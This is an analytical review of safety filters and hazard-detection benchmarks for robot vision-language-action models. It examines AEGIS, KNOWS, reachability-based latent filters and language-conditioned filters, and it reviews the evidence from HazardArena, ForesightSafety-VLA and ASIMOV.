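To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They took four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites and made two versions of each task, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. They ran each of the resulting 32 scenarios 50 times, varying the objects' positions, for 1,600 episodes.

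The first version of the paper claims improvements of 59.16% in obstacle avoidance and 17.25% in task success. These are percentage points, as avoidance rose from 18.69% to 77.85% of episodes and task success from 50.88% to 68.13%. The relative gains are 317% and 34%. In these runs the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it. The current version adds runs with rotation, where the gains are smaller, and its abstract claims "over 50%" and "nearly 10%". The table gives the rates for π0.5 alone and then with AEGIS.

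| Suite | Avoidance, no rotation | Avoidance, with rotation | Task success, no rotation | Task success, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% → 75.5% | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.8% → 73.3% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 23.8% → 81.5% | 20.0% → 76.5% | 54.3% → 75.3% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 23.0% → 74.8% | 18.0% → 71.3% | 53.8% → 80.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long | 12.8% → 79.6% | 16.5% → 59.8% | 35.8% → 43.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
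| Average | 18.7% → 77.9% | 17.1% → 68.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

This is a large improvement for a filter that needs no retraining and adds less than half a millisecond per step. Collisions still occur in about 500 of the 1,600 episodes with rotation. On the Long suite, a set of multi-step tasks, the filter raises task success by eight points without rotation but lowers it by eight points with rotation. Hu and colleagues observe that evading an obstacle can move the arm to positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, from which the VLA fails to recover.

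Others who ran the filter got results similar to those with rotation. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 64.69% avoidance for AEGIS. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured 69.25% after replacing GLM-4.5V with another VLM, Qwen3-VL. In both papers, the robot finished its task without a collision in slightly less than half of the episodes.

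According to the *SafeLIBERO* README, the benchmark's collision check first identifies which obstacle is in the workspace. Agarwal and Raghunathan report that the released code flags an episode if this obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. The benchmark therefore has one designated hazard per scene, the same number that AEGIS asks the model to name. If that hazard is a milk carton, a robot that avoids it but knocks over a glass beside it still gets a perfect score for avoidance. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how much naming only one hazard reduces safety in a scene with several.

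Collisions were also much more common in some scenarios than in others. Without rotation, AEGIS hit the obstacle in 34 of 50 episodes when the robot had to put chocolate pudding into a basket with the obstacle near the pudding. In four other scenarios it never hit anything. If every episode had carried the same 22% risk, results this extreme would be practically impossible. A robot that worked all day in scenes like the pudding one would collide much more often than the average suggests. It might still appear to succeed, since the pudding reached the basket in 92% of the pudding episodes.

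### How much of this is perception?

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception "rather than the control logic", citing misidentified obstacles, inaccurate grounding, and point filtering that makes the obstacle appear too small. They add that unguarded parts of the arm may occasionally collide. They don't report how many collisions each cause accounts for.

Agarwal and Raghunathan report some of the missing numbers. They ran the static benchmark with one controller and varied which parts of the arm the filter guards and whether it estimates the hazard's shape and position from images or receives the exact values from the simulator. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

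| Guarded parts | Hazard estimated from images | Exact hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

With only the gripper guarded, perfect perception removes 9.4 of the 31.3 points, less than a third. In a separate experiment, reported in *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated AEGIS with a filter that took the obstacle's outline from the simulator, and their robot still collided in about 21% of static episodes. Both experiments used reimplementations, so the shares in the original system may differ, but the results make it unlikely that perception errors explain most of AEGIS's collisions.

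Even with an exact hazard and the forearm guarded, one episode in seven ends in a collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan don't break these collisions down by cause, but they name several gaps between their filter and the theory. The elbow and upper arm are still unguarded, the program only approximates how the links move, and if it has no solution, the robot executes the VLA's unfiltered command. The 1 mm rule probably contributes too, because the obstacle can move without the robot touching it, such as when the arm pushes another object into it. In their tests with the filter on, the robot had touched the hazard in only 48% of the episodes the rule flagged.

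### Guarding more of the arm around moving hazards

Agarwal and Raghunathan's own filter turns a hazard's name into an ellipsoid the same way AEGIS does, but extends the later steps. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the program. To follow a moving hazard, the software uses optical flow, which tracks how small patches of an image shift from frame to frame. It updates the centre of the hazard's ellipsoid every five control steps, assuming that the hazard stays at the same height and hardly rotates.

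Across six test conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, the collision rate was 65.62% for π0.5 alone, 35.74% with AEGIS and 27.27% with the new filter. The gap between the two filters was smaller on the static benchmark, where the rate was 30.75% with AEGIS and 27.00% with the new filter. In tests on a small physical arm, some with a person carrying the hazard, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the new filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal and Raghunathan claim a guarantee only for a fixed hazard under ideal conditions, and they correctly call the lower collision rate an empirical result.

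The filter depends on the VLM's choice of hazard as much as AEGIS does, because the VLM still names one object at the start and the software tracks that object for the rest of the episode. In one moving-hazard condition, Agarwal and Raghunathan found the same collision rate, 22.44%, with the VLM's names and with corrected ones. In 6 of 624 episodes, however, the VLM gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

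An error rate of 1% is low, but the test was easy, with one designated hazard per scene and sometimes a short list of candidate names. The VLM also gave the same wrong phrase in all six episodes, so a majority vote would probably have selected it. A wrong name does more harm than a wrong position, because an ellipsoid around another object protects the hazard only by chance. When Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the ellipsoid 5 cm away from the static hazard, the filter still kept 73% of its benefit.

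### Reading the target from the VLA's attention

KNOWS, a filter by Park and colleagues, identifies the object the robot is reaching for and treats every other detected object as an obstacle. It doesn't need hazards to be named, so an object that a model would have overlooked still gets a constraint, as long as the detector finds it.

The software infers the target from the VLA's attention heads. Like other transformers, π0.5 has many of these components, which calculate how strongly each part of the output should draw on each part of the input. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads in four episodes, found a few that concentrate on the object the robot is about to grasp or the place where it will put it, and use the best one. At each step, for each object, the software adds up this head's attention over the last few frames and divides the sum by the object's area in the image, so that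 large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The object with the highest score becomes the target if it leads by a set margin. Otherwise there is no target, and the filter treats everything as an obstacle.

A segmentation model updates the objects' positions 20 times a second, which a large VLM would be too slow to do. The table gives collision rates averaged over the four suites. The middle row is the imitation of AEGIS, which uses the correct obstacle but never updates the obstacle's position.

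| Filter | Obstacle near target | Obstacle in path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| One correct obstacle, fixed at the start | 17.8% | 23.9% | 70.8% |
| KNOWS | 23.6% | 31.3% | 26.9% |

With moving obstacles, the gain is 44 points, and the fixed filter loses nearly all of its protection. KNOWS does six to seven points worse than its competitor on static obstacles, but that competitor gets the identity of the object to avoid from the simulator, an advantage no real robot would have.

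Park and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. They call their barrier, h, a practical margin because it combines two separation conditions into one. They could claim more, since a non-negative value of h does mean that a plane separates the two ellipsoids. The method has three weaker points. The program uses a linear approximation of h at each step, a separate controller decides how the joints carry out the command, and the gripper is the only part of the robot with an ellipsoid. If the program has no solution, the robot stops, which is a better default than executing the unfiltered command.

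KNOWS depends less on a model's choice of hazard, but it depends on two other things instead. The first is the detector, which Park and colleagues trained to find the movable objects in these scenes. It may not recognise a hand reaching into the workspace.

The filter also depends on the VLA itself, the component whose mistakes it is supposed to correct. In 80 episodes where they only recorded the VLA's attention, Park and colleagues found that its density on the correct object early in the task predicted success. A randomly chosen successful episode had a higher density than a failed one 89% of the time. They suggest using this density as a confidence signal, but the result also means that the attention tends to be least reliable in the episodes that fail. If the VLA mistakes a full glass for the cup it should fetch, its attention may settle on the glass, and the filter then removes the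 glass from its list of obstacles just as the gripper approaches it.

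## Filters learned from images and language

AEGIS and KNOWS use neural networks to find obstacles, but they still use a formula for the gap between two ellipsoids to determine which commands the gripper may execute. Such formulas are much harder to write for spilled liquid or a toppling stack, so some researchers train a network to estimate directly from the camera image whether a command is safe. This network approximates a function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory with its own proof of safety.

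### The worst margin still ahead

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the state s is a failure and positive otherwise. Distance to the hazard is a typical choice. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will reach from s onward if it acts as well as it can. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

A robot with a braking limit of 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. At that speed and 1 m from the hazard, its margin is 1 m, but V is −1 because even full braking would leave it 1 m inside the hazard. For this robot, V = d − v²/2, where d is its distance from the hazard and v is its speed.

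For a robot that acts in steps, let f(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a. The value then satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

The worst margin is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin that remains after the best action. The filter scores a command with Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s), V(f(s, a))}. It executes the nominal command if its Q is non-negative, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

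If V(s) ≥ 0, the Bellman equation implies that at least one action leads to a state where V is also non-negative. The filter therefore always has a safe action available, and the robot never leaves the set where V ≥ 0. This is the largest set the robot can stay in without failing.

### Why a trained network loses the proof

Classical methods calculate V on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a robot with three state variables needs a million grid points, and an arm with 23 needs 10⁴⁶. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V or Q.

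The proof assumes that the Bellman equation holds at every state the robot can reach. Training only reduces the average squared difference between the equation's two sides over sampled transitions, and a low average still allows large errors in rare states. If the network assigns 0.1 to a state whose true value is −0.1, the filter lets the robot enter it, and no later action can prevent the failure. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) warns that a learned value function can differ substantially from the true one.

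A common training method also makes the value too high. It replaces the right-hand side of the equation with (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a))}, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. Suppose an arm keeps a margin of 10 cm until an unavoidable collision, where the margin is −2 cm. The true value is −2 cm throughout. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value turns negative only 18 steps before the collision, or 0.9 seconds at 20 steps per second. Designers usually require Q to exceed a small positive threshold, which compensates for part of this error.

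Verification can recover some guarantees after training. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) bounds how far a network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation anywhere in a region, then uses that bound to derive sets that provably lie inside the true reachable set and sets that provably contain it. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) verified networks on nine benchmark tasks. Such guarantees typically assume known dynamics and a well-specified failure set, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes, but a camera image provides neither.

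A filter that works from images first compresses them into a list of numbers called a latent. A value function and a fallback policy then operate on the latent instead of the state, as *AnySafe* (2025) describes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state may have the same latent, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. Many of these filters also learn from futures predicted by a second network, whose errors carry over into the value. *When World Models Lie* proposes using the lowest value over a set of possible latents, and enlarging the set when recent predictions have been poor.

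### One network for many written constraints

Most latent filters guard against one fixed kind of failure, so adding a rule requires training a new filter. *AnySafe* lets the user specify the failure with a picture. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets the user specify it with a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box".

Including the constraint in the VLA's instruction does not ensure that the VLA obeys it. When Tabbara and colleagues told π0.5 not to hit or grasp any object, it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. Their filter uses the vision-language part of the same π0.5 as an encoder. At each step, the encoder receives two camera images, the arm's pose and the constraint, and outputs 968 lists of 2,048 numbers each. The software averages these lists into one, z.

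Two small networks take z as input. The critic estimates Q(z, a), and the actor proposes actions with a high Q. Because z includes the sentence, the same scene can have different values under different constraints. If the nominal command's Q is too low, the filter samples 100 or 200 alternatives, depending on the task, and executes the acceptable one closest to the nominal command. If none is acceptable, it executes the actor's average action.

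During training, the simulator supplies the true margin, which is the distance between the arm and the named obstacle minus a 2 cm threshold. The networks therefore learn from perfect labels even when their inputs are images.

Tabbara and colleagues compared one general filter with a set of filters, each trained for a single constraint, on two simulated tasks. In Safe Grab, the robot puts a block in a goal region, and in Safe Wipe, it wipes a dirty patch. The constraint names which one or two of three objects the robot must avoid, and the nominal controller ignores it. They tested both kinds of filter with images and with the simulator's true state as input, using the same 50 scenes per task.

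| Filter | Input | Safe Grab success | Safe Grab collisions | Safe Wipe success | Safe Wipe collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| One per constraint | True state | 62% | 48% | 14.9% | 18% |
| General | True state | 60% | 46% | 8.6% | 48% |
| One per constraint | Images | 54% | 56% | 6.4% | 58% |
| General | Images | 40% | 46% | 6.4% | 72% |

Success in Safe Grab means the block reaches the goal, with or without a collision. In Safe Wipe, success is the share of dirt removed. When the general filter uses images in Safe Wipe, the robot leaves nearly all the dirt and still hits an obstacle in 72% of scenes.

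The general filter and the separate ones are equally safe on Safe Grab with the true state, since the difference of two percentage points is one scene out of 50. On Safe Wipe, the gap between 18% and 48% is too large to be chance, and perception doesn't explain it, because both filters received the exact positions of the objects.

### Perception or the value function?

An exact value function would prevent every collision in scenes that start from a safe state. On Safe Grab, collisions occurred in 46% of scenes with the general filter even when it had the true state, so the learned critic and actor caused them. The rate was also 46% with images, so these results give no reason to expect that better perception alone would reduce collisions on this task. With images instead of the true state, task success fell from 60% to 40%, and the share of time steps in which the filter intervened rose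 from 9% to 18%.

On Safe Wipe, switching from the true state to images raised the collision rate from 48% to 72% for the general filter and from 18% to 58% for the separate filters. Perception probably explains much of this increase, but less training may also have contributed. The networks given the true state trained for 10,000 rounds and those given images for only 1,000, with the same number of simulation steps per round.

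Videos of the failures show both kinds of error. When the arm and an obstacle overlap in the main camera's view, an image without depth doesn't show whether they touch. When two forbidden objects are close together, the filter may steer the arm away from one and into the other, even if it has the correct positions of both.

Tabbara and colleagues suspect that averaging the encoder's output discards spatial detail, so they tried a learned weighting in a simpler test with two objects. On Safe Grab, the robot touched permitted objects more often with no extra collisions, but on Safe Wipe, collisions rose from 38% to 64%. The learned weighting also increased the memory for each stored training example from 8 KB to 7.6 MB. Adapting the encoder may be more promising. The language-conditioned filter leaves π0.5 unchanged, but in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025),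 an earlier paper from the same group, fine-tuning the vision network during filter training substantially improved collision avoidance.

The search for a close alternative also takes about 220 ms per step, while the robot needs a command every 50 ms. The simulator paused while the filter ran, which is not possible with a moving arm. Skipping the search and executing the actor's output directly takes 43 ms. With the true state, skipping the search raised collisions from 46% to 60% on Safe Grab and lowered them from 48% to 38% on Safe Wipe.

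### Objects the filter has not seen

A filter could lower the collision rate by avoiding every object, including those the constraint doesn't cover. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one in the constraint. They steered the robot toward the named object in one run and the unnamed object in another. They then repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the filter's training.

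| Task | Objects | Touched the named object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Safe Grab | New | 52% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Safe Wipe | New | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects, the filter clearly responds to the sentence. With new objects on Safe Grab, the gap shrinks from 48 points to 8, so the robot touches the forbidden object almost as often as the permitted one. On Safe Wipe, the gap changes little, from 18 points to 14, but the filter blocks less overall. Tabbara and colleagues call this partial transfer, which is a fair description of the Safe Wipe result but overstates how well the filter transfers on Safe Grab.

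The results look better on the third task, in which the robot has to stack coloured blocks and the constraint names the block to grasp next. With images, the general filter kept the right order in 80% of scenes with three blocks and 64% with four. With new colours, the rate was 82% with three blocks but fell to 44% with four.

The three-block scores are weaker evidence than they seem. One block is the base, and of the other two, the scenes always place the wrong one nearer to the gripper. A filter could get every order right by ignoring the sentence and always picking the farther block. With four blocks, distance no longer determines the right choice, and performance drops.

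Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will meet the constraints. The filter also handles only the kinds of constraint it was trained on, such as avoiding or approaching an object.

### Classifiers as barriers

In these experiments the simulator measured the margin. A spill may have no distance to measure, so a designer might ask a VLM whether an image shows a failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models this way on 250 images with violations and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, but it recognised only 56.4% of the violations. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8%, and two models recognised none. A value function trained on Gemini's labels would learn that about 44% of these failures are safe, and even a perfect solution of the Bellman equation would not correct that error.

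*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) applies a control barrier function (CBF) filter to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a robot's planned motion in many small steps. Random noise rarely satisfies a constraint, so the method adds a term to the barrier function h that makes the sum non-negative at the start and shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, a quadratic program makes the smallest correction that keeps the sum from falling too fast. If the barrier condition holds at every step, the finished sample has h ≥ 0.

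This works well when h is a formula. For a policy that pushes a T-shaped block, h limited how sharply the planned path could bend. Over 100 episodes, violations fell from an average of 14 per episode to none, and the robot did its task equally well. The program enforces only a linear approximation of the condition, so the theorem does not strictly guarantee zero violations.

Gadginmath and colleagues then tried constraints without a formula, such as keeping inappropriate content out of images. They defined h using CLIP scores, which rate how well an image matches a text, and neural classifiers. These attempts failed several times. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe samples a high safety score, so the condition held trivially and the filter stayed inactive. The experiments were preliminary, so they show that this failure occurs but not how often.

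Suppose h is the safety score minus 0.5. An unsafe image that scores 0.9 has h = 0.4, and the program treats it like a safe image with the same score. As with the deleted hazard, the filter misses the danger, even though the constraint is still on the list. The filter may also fail when it does act, because it changes the sample in the direction that raises the score fastest. Attackers fool classifiers in the same way, with small changes that raise a score without changing what the image shows.

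Gadginmath and colleagues rightly conclude that their theorem guarantees that the sample ends up in the set where h ≥ 0, but not that this set matches what people mean by safe. They found a related gap in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on latents. Enforcing a constraint on the latent did not make the constraint hold exactly in the decoded image.

### Constraints stated by the user

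Tabbara and colleagues' filter relies on a person to name the hazard. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter for a wheeled robot that also relies on a person to do this. This second filter keeps language, perception and control in separate modules, so an engineer can inspect each module's output.

GPT-4o translates the user's instruction into a short form with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. Two segmentation models then find the object in the camera image, and depth readings place it on a map. Feng and colleagues tested the translation on twelve instructions, five times each, and 52 of the 60 answers were correct. In the other eight, GPT-4o asked the user for clarification, which is better than giving a wrong constraint. None of the 60 answers was wrong, but the error rate could still be as high as 5% at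 95% confidence, and it could be higher for instructions unlike these twelve.

The filter estimates the same quantity as V but recomputes it at every step. It simulates 50 random command sequences, refines the best one in a second round, and keeps the sequence whose smallest margin is largest. The robot executes the nominal command if it leaves a margin of more than 25 cm, and otherwise follows the sequence the search found. A second version picks the safe command closest to the nominal one.

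A random search may overlook a safe sequence, but any sequence it finds is one the robot could follow. If the map and the motion model are correct, the estimate is therefore never too high for the period simulated, whereas a trained network's estimate can be too high or too low. Feng and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee that the robot stays safe after that period. This matters little in practice for their simulated robot, which can stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s in half a second, within 38 cm.

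Each of 22 instructions was run five times in simulated homes and gardens. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot obeyed the instruction throughout.

| Instruction | Runs | Language filter | Geometry-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object or area | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Do not pass beneath | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Move slowly near or on something | 30 | 93% | 17% |
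| Combinations | 15 | 93% | 33% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 100% | 0% |

In total, the robot followed the instruction in 107 of 110 runs. It reached its goal safely in 92% of the runs with "beneath" instructions, but in only 60% of those with vague warnings. One such warning was "fruits can fall from the trees", from which GPT-4o had to infer that the robot should not go under the trees.

These results are much better than those of the latent filter, but the test was easier. The simulated sensors had no noise, the surroundings were static, and the robot always knew its own position. The results also reflect the whole system, not just the filter, because the path planner received the forbidden regions too and would have avoided most of them without a filter.

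The results depended heavily on locating the object correctly. Feng and colleagues also tested their filter with Safe-Lang, an earlier system that marks objects more coarsely. With Safe-Lang, the robot followed only 70% of the instructions to avoid an object or area, and in 45% of those runs the system marked so much space as forbidden that the robot ran out of time. In a real office, where a user told the robot not to go under a standing desk, Safe-Lang again blocked the way. With Feng and colleagues' system, the robot reached the goal without passing under the desk, despite noisy depth readings and drift in its position estimate.

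Naming the hazard therefore removes only one source of omissions. If the user says "avoid the rugs" and the segmentation models miss a rug, the map contains no forbidden region for that rug, even though GPT-4o translated the instruction correctly. Feng and colleagues list missed detections, ambiguous instructions and position drift as possible causes of a wrong safe set. The user also has to think of the hazard, and someone who warns the robot about the stairs may not have noticed that the floor is wet.

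## Tests of whether models notice hazards

To bound the risk from omitted constraints, a designer needs to know how often the model that supplies them misses a hazard. Some researchers measure this directly by showing a model a scene and checking whether it reports the hazard. Others give a robot a dangerous task and count how often it does harm. That count also depends on the robot's skill, because a robot that is told to put a fork in a socket but drops it on the way does no harm, just like one that refuses.

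### Twin scenes

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each dangerous scene with safe twins to distinguish caution from lack of skill. The twins share the room, the starting positions and the kind of movement, and differ only in what makes one dangerous. For example, the robot is told to put a power bank on a tray in a safe twin and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. The benchmark has 51 dangerous scenarios in seven categories (food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity), and the main tests use ten pairs.

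The simulator records how far the robot gets. An attempt means the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. A commit means the gripper or the object it carries reaches a critical region, such as the space just above a pet's bowl, from which harm would normally follow. Success means the robot finishes the task, which in a dangerous twin means it completes the hazard. A robot that carries a fork to the socket and then drops it counts as a commit.

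Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks, with no dangerous instructions. The table shows their results averaged over the ten pairs.

| VLA | Safe twin: commit | Dangerous twin: commit | Safe twin: success | Dangerous twin: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 53% | 44% | 25% | 22% |
| NORA | 68% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
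| π0 | 66% | 61% | 36% | 33% |

Caution can explain at most the small gaps between the twins. Even these gaps may reflect unfamiliarity instead, since the robots had never practised with the objects and targets in the dangerous twins. The commit rate also reveals risks that are not visible in the success rate. When the task was to insert something into an outlet, NORA completed the hazardous action slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed to it much more often (62% against 46%).

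Success on the safe and unsafe twins rose together during training. At an early checkpoint, π0 never spiked a drink, for example by dropping medication into the glass, but by the end it did so in 34% of episodes. Chen and colleagues call this hazard amplification. The early model could hardly do the safe tasks either, so the results show that the robot became more skilled and that nothing stopped it from using the skill for harm. They don't show that training made the model less cautious, although the name suggests this. Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning also suppresses safety knowledge that the underlying VLM had, but this comparison cannot test that.

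### A VLM that can veto the robot

The first remedy adds a safety layer without changing the VLA. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open VLM with 32 billion parameters, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, and outputs "allow" or "refuse". If the output is "refuse", the robot holds still before it reaches the commit stage.

| Hazard category | Dangerous scenes recognised | Safe scenes refused |
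|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemicals | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The VLM missed 23% of hazards on average, but it missed none of the electrical hazards and all of the property hazards. In one example, the robot was about to throw away valuables, and the VLM rated the risk at 0.1 out of 1 and allowed the action. Repeating the question would not have helped, because Chen and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, a setting meant to produce the same answer each time.

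The VLM recognised 83.3% of dangerous scenes when given the picture and the text, 91.6% with the text alone and 24.2% with the picture alone. The low picture-only score shows that this test is largely about recognising dangerous requests. It doesn't show that the model is bad at interpreting pictures, since twins can look alike and differ mainly in the instruction. When a robot uses a filter such as AEGIS, the instruction is usually harmless and the hazard is an object that nobody mentioned, so 83.3% is a poor estimate of how often a VLM would notice a hazard for such a filter.

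### Teaching the robot to refuse

The second remedy changes the VLA's training. For each dangerous instruction, software generates a demonstration in which the arm approaches the work area and then returns to its starting pose. Chen and colleagues mixed equal numbers of these and safe demonstrations. In simulation, π0's commit rate on dangerous twins fell from 61% to 6%, and VLA-Adapter's fell from 44% to 3%. Success on safe tasks stayed the same or rose by one percentage point.

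The remaining failures were mostly in twins that look and sound almost alike, such as handing an object to a baby, where the danger depends on the object. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface patterns that usually accompany danger. Their refusal demonstrations came from the same scenario templates as the tests, so the low rates don't show that a robot would refuse a kind of hazard it wasn't trained to refuse.

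The comparison was repeated on a real Franka Panda arm controlled by π0, with 100 trials for each instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was off and the cigarette was unlit.

| Task | Safe-only training: safe success | Safe-only training: hazard completed | With refusals: safe success | With refusals: hazard completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
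| Insert into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Two completed hazards in 500 trials is a very good result, especially since the trials included the valuables that the VLM layer failed to protect. But the trials covered only five dangerous instructions, each repeated 100 times with small changes in where the objects lay. The result is therefore strong evidence about those five instructions but weak evidence about others.

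### Physical, linguistic and perceptual hazards

A miss rate is more useful if the designer knows which part of the system failed. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts hazards into 13 categories in three families. The physical family covers excessive force, heat, lack of clearance, two arms that come too close, and steps in the wrong order. The linguistic family covers instructions that are dangerous, contradictory or ambiguous, and text injected to change the robot's goal. The perceptual family covers poor lighting, an awkward viewpoint, hidden objects, and images designed to fool the model.

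For a safety filter, physical, perceptual and linguistic problems call for different tests. Once a model has detected a pan and recognized that it is hot, the filter can compute a physical margin, such as the distance to the pan. Perceptual problems can cause the model to miss the pan. Linguistic problems matter most when a user's sentence supplies the constraint, as in Feng and colleagues' filter for a wheeled robot.

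Lyu and colleagues tested VLAs and other learned policies in 66 simulated scenarios and recorded whether each episode broke a physical safety limit. The best of the four policies with full results, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 48% of its episodes and broke a limit in one in eight of these. The weakest, ACT, completed 32% and broke a limit in three of every eight. More capable policies were therefore safer, whereas in HazardArena they completed more of the harmful tasks. The two results are compatible because the task itself is the harm in HazardArena, so skill helps a robot finish it, while the harm in Lyu and colleagues' scenarios is an accident along the way, which a skilled robot avoids more easily.

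Rewording an instruction made little difference to safety, but ambiguous or injected instructions, crowded scenes and degraded images reduced it sharply. With degraded images, the robots accumulated more risk before their success rate collapsed, so an operator who watched only task success could overlook the problem. Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that robots need better perception and control, not just filters added afterwards, is plausible, but they did not test any filters.

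### Hazards reported without evidence

Some tests measure whether models report hazards that aren't there. *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 260 photographs of construction sites in which annotators had marked 421 hazards. It counted a false report as a hallucination if the picture showed none of the signs that the reported hazard requires, for example if a model reported a fall risk where nobody was working at height.

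With a plain prompt, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, missed a third of the hazards, and 55% of the hazards it reported were hallucinations. Orooje and colleagues then added retrieval, which finds the five most similar pictures in a collection of 1,040 annotated ones and gives their annotations to the VLM as precedents. On top of this, they added a checklist that allows the VLM to report a hazard only if it sees at least one sign each of unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and a missing safeguard. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall.

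| Method | Precision | Recall | Missed, of 421 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.1% | 65.8% | 144 | about 337 |
| Structured prompt | 61.2% | 70.3% | 125 | about 188 |
| Majority of five answers | 67.4% | 72.4% | 116 | about 147 |
| Checklist only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 59 | about 39 |
| Retrieval only | 95.0% | 89.8% | 43 | about 20 |
| Retrieval and checklist | 98.7% | 89.9% | 43 | about 5 |

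Retrieval reduced both false hazards and omissions, so getting fewer omissions doesn't always mean accepting more false hazards. The checklist then removed most of the remaining false hazards but hardly any of the omissions, and about one hazard in ten still went unreported. When the system then wrote a full report with the relevant regulations, some unsupported hazards came back, and precision fell to 93.9%.

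The retrieval and test photographs came from the same three public sources, although Orooje and colleagues did not put pictures of the same site in both sets. A household robot would need its own collection of precedents, and retrieval may help less with scenes unlike any in that collection.

Poor image quality increased missed hazards more than false reports. The complete system's recall was 93.5% on clear images, 80.6% when something partly hid the hazard and 77.2% on blurred images, while precision stayed above 90%. It therefore missed hazards three and a half times as often on blurred images as on clear ones. A moving robot takes many blurred pictures, and errors on them would mostly leave its filter with too few constraints.

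### Frontier models and the small ones on board

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are the best-known tests of physical common sense. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues turned hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at picking the most likely injury from four options. This is easier than noticing a hazard, because the question already prompts the model to look for an injury. On video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1.

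When the models had to point at objects a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight, even the best model broke the limits in 38.6% of cases. Smaller models in the same families generally did worse, but they improved a lot with more time to reason.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, to test models that direct a robot and must resolve uncertainty about safety. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains for the model in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. These gains don't measure a filter's miss rate. In tests by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, the same model's miss rate roughly tripled when it had to answer through predefined functions.

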